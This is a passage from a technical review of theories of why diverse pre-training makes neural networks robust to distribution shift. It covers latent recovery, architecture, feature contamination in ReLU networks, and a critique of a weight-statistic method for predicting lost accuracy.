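Zhang, Chen and Chen also study a distribution shift in which at most r of the latents are −1 during training, but any number can be −1 at test time. An invented example with two latents and r = 1 shows how recovering the latents could help. The network sees x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁z₂, and has to output z₂. The table compares the lowest-degree rules that fit the three training cases.

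| | Latents | Input | Correct answer | Rule on the input: 1 − x₁ + x₂ | Rule on the latents: z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Test | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | −1 |

But their theorem about this shift concerns a different kind of task, a product of q latents with q greater than r, and its proof contains an error. The proof uses the fact that only one function of degree at most r fits the training data, and concludes that this function is correct everywhere. That conclusion is false because the correct function has degree q.

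Changing the task in the example to z₁z₂ shows the problem. The lowest-degree rule on the latents is then z₁ + z₂ − 1, which fits all three training cases but gives −3 on the test case instead of 1. The lowest-degree rule on the raw input does better because x₂ equals z₁z₂.

The argument does work for tasks with degree at most r on the latents, like the one in the table. Recovering the latents therefore helps with extrapolation if the new task is a simple function of them. The team makes a similar point about images, where representing their meaning helps with questions about concepts but may make it harder to predict a particular pixel's brightness.

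### The role of architecture

Which functions count as simple depends on the network's building blocks. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that their recovery theorem still holds for a different set of building blocks if that set preserves the degrees of the original products. If the new set doesn't preserve them, the representation that counts as simplest can be a complicated scrambling of the latents, even when the tasks are the same.

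They illustrate this with networks that fit polynomials. A ReLU network can approximate x² closely between −1 and 1, but it does so with straight pieces, which move away from the curve outside that range. They replaced half the ReLUs in each layer with equal numbers of the functions u and u². The modified networks did much better between −2 and 2 after training only between −1 and 1.

The same change helped a transformer predict the paths of falling and colliding balls that were larger and faster than those in training. Both versions had almost no training error, so the difference came from how they extrapolated. These experiments support the claim about architecture, but they don't test whether more tasks lead a network to recover latents.

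### What the available theories cover

A full explanation of why diverse pre-training improves robustness would have to cover the data, its diversity, how a non-linear network learns from it, how the network adapts to a task, and the distribution shift. The table compares the two theories above with four discussed earlier: the single-task theorems on feature contamination, the max-sum threshold for copying tokens, the logistic-regression theorem about fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues' theory of contrastive learning across domains.

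| Theory | Data structure | Measure of diversity | Non-linear training | Adaptation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task diversity | Tasks share a representation | ν | No, assumes the best fit | New function on a frozen representation | New task, same inputs |
| World models | Latents generate the input | Number of tasks and their degrees | No, assumes the lowest degree | New function on the latents | New combinations of latents |
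| Feature contamination | Core and background features | None | Yes, two-layer ReLU network | None | Background changes sign |
| Max-sum ratio | Sequences with a repeated trigger | Max-sum ratio | Partly, one step per weight matrix | None | New gaps |
| Logistic regression | Classes that overlap | None | No, linear model | Training from pre-trained weights | Inputs outside the span of the training data |
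| Contrastive learning | Connections between classes and domains | None | No, assumes the strongest patterns | Linear classifier trained on one domain | Another domain, seen without labels |

None of the six theories fully covers both data and optimisation. Those with a general measure of diversity assume the result of training, while the contamination theorems analyse training in detail but cover only one task. Zhang and colleagues say that proving their conjecture about linearisation would require a more detailed treatment of both the pre-training data and stochastic gradient descent, which they leave to future work.

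### A sketch of the missing theorem

The following extension of the core/background model is an illustration, not a proof. It shows what such a theorem would have to establish.

Give each feature j a sign sⱼ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength zⱼ between 0 and 1. The input is

x = Σ sⱼ zⱼ mⱼ

where the vectors mⱼ are perpendicular. There can be one task per feature, and the label of task t is sₜ. Shape is then the core feature of one task and part of the background of another, whose core feature might be lighting. If only one sign varies and the others are always +1, this becomes the single-task model with one core feature.

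All the tasks share a layer of ReLU neurons without biases. Let aₜₖ be neuron k's output weight for task t. Under the hinge loss, the average push on the neuron's weight for feature j is proportional to

aⱼₖ E[active × zⱼ] + Σ aₜₖ E[active × sₜ sⱼ zⱼ]

where "active" is 1 if the neuron responds and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all tasks except j. Each average includes only examples that still have some loss on the task in question. The first part is the *own-task term*, which teaches the neuron about a feature because some task needs it. The second part is the *cross-task term*, which causes contamination.

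The table gives both terms for the lighting feature, with an average strength of 0.5 and relevant output weights of 1. In the first row, the neuron is active on 90% of one shape class and 10% of the other, as in the earlier contamination example.

| Pre-training | Own-task term | Cross-task term |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task, always by day | none | 0.20 |
| Shape task, by day and by night | none | 0 |
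| Shape and lighting tasks, by day and by night | 0.25 | 0 |

The cross-task term cancels in the last two rows by symmetry. If the signs are independent and balanced, each image is as common as the one with all its signs reversed. A neuron without a bias is active on exactly one of the two, and sₜsⱼ is the same for both. The average is therefore half the average of sₜsⱼzⱼ over all images, which is zero.

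Varied lighting prevents contamination, as in the single-task model, but here a task about lighting also makes the network keep lighting as a feature. The conjecture that pre-training linearises background features without removing them therefore requires both variation in those features and tasks about them.

### Separating features across neurons

The cross-task terms can cancel even when each neuron responds to more than one feature. With two tasks, a neuron's weights for shape and lighting grow in proportion to its two output weights. If all the output weights are ±1, four types of neuron develop, with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The shape-task output adds the first two activations and subtracts the other two, which gives twice the value of the shape feature, whatever the lighting.

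The two contaminated neurons in the earlier example couldn't do this, because both had a positive weight on the background.

The table also shows what happens if we freeze the four neurons and fit a new linear probe to them, starting from zero and using only daytime images.

| Shape | Lighting | Four neurons | Pre-trained shape output | New probe trained by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
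| −0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The probe fails at night because the second and fourth neurons gave no output on its training images, so it never learned weights for them. If the feature strengths varied, those neurons would sometimes be active by day, and the failure would be partial. A probe on the network's two pre-trained outputs, one for shape and one for lighting, would still work at night, because the updates to its lighting weight cancel, as in a linear network. The theorem therefore has to specify which layer the new task uses, since a network can separate shape and lighting in one layer but mix them in the layer before it.

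It also has to keep the cross-task terms small throughout training, and several things could prevent this:

- **Correlated features.** If the signs of shape and lighting match in 90% of images, the term is 0.20, as large as when all the images show daytime.
- **Biases.** A neuron with a bias can respond mainly to one combination, such as one shape by day. If it is active on 90% of those images and 10% of the rest, the term is 0.10.
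- **Fitted examples.** As the network learns, examples with no remaining loss drop out of the averages, and those that remain may not be balanced.

Pooling narrow datasets wouldn't be enough either. If all the images with shape labels show daytime scenes, adding a separate set of images with lighting labels doesn't balance the lighting in the shape task. This might be one reason Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing data sources didn't combine their strengths, though their experiments didn't test this explanation.

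If the sketch is right, neurons that have learned the background during narrow training should mostly have positive weights on it, whichever class they favour. After diverse training, positive and negative weights should be about equally common. Researchers could check this in small networks with known features.

### Predicting robustness from the weights

Nobody has a full list of features for large models, so a practical theory would need to make measurable predictions without one. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose that statistics of a model's pre-trained weights can predict how much accuracy the model loses under shift.

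The theory from Bae's team uses the *stable rank* of a model's features, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. Singular values measure how strongly the features vary in different directions. Values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal values give 3. The team proves that, under six conditions, a model whose features spread into more weak directions loses more accuracy under the shift. One condition is that the shift adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. The result counts against the idea that having more features makes a network more robust.

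In tests on 116 models, a single weight statistic used for all of them had a rank correlation of only 0.245 with lost accuracy. The models were in 15 groups with similar architecture, pre-training method and, in some cases, type of data. With a different statistic for each group, the average strength of the correlation was 0.824, and the statistics put 92% of pairs of models within groups in the right order.

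However, Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic and its direction using the same accuracy losses that they then used to calculate these correlations. Their significance tests don't correct for that choice. Four groups have only five models each, so an unrelated statistic has a 13% chance of a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, in any one of them. With ten independent, unrelated statistics, the chance that at least one reaches that level is about 75%. The team also excluded four models because those models broke the pattern in their groups.

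The team's choice of statistic sometimes went against the theory. For language models that predict the next word, the theory predicts that accuracy falls more when weight sizes vary more across layers. Among 16 such models, the correlation ran the other way (−0.74), and the team used average weight size instead. In six of the 15 groups, the number of parameters predicted the loss of accuracy at least as well as the chosen statistic.

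Tests on new models are better evidence, because the team recorded its predictions first. The team predicted the direction correctly for all three new families. Two of those tests compared only two models each, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In one of them, the team had also classed the larger protein model as fragile, but it was the most robust in the comparison. In the third test, on models of brain recordings, the correlation was 0.82 across 11 models, excluding LUNA-base, which contradicted the prediction.

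The team also changed the features of 22 language models directly, keeping only the 64 strongest directions. On average, this reduced the accuracy lost under shift by 24%, and the models kept 87.5% of their original accuracy on familiar data. But as with effective robustness, a model can improve on this measure by getting worse on familiar data. For example, if a model that scores 80% on familiar data and 60% under shift changed by those averages, its loss would shrink from 20 points to 15.2, but its scores would fall to 70% and 54.8%. In the two cases where the team measured stable rank before and after repairing a model, stable rank rose while the loss of accuracy fell, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.
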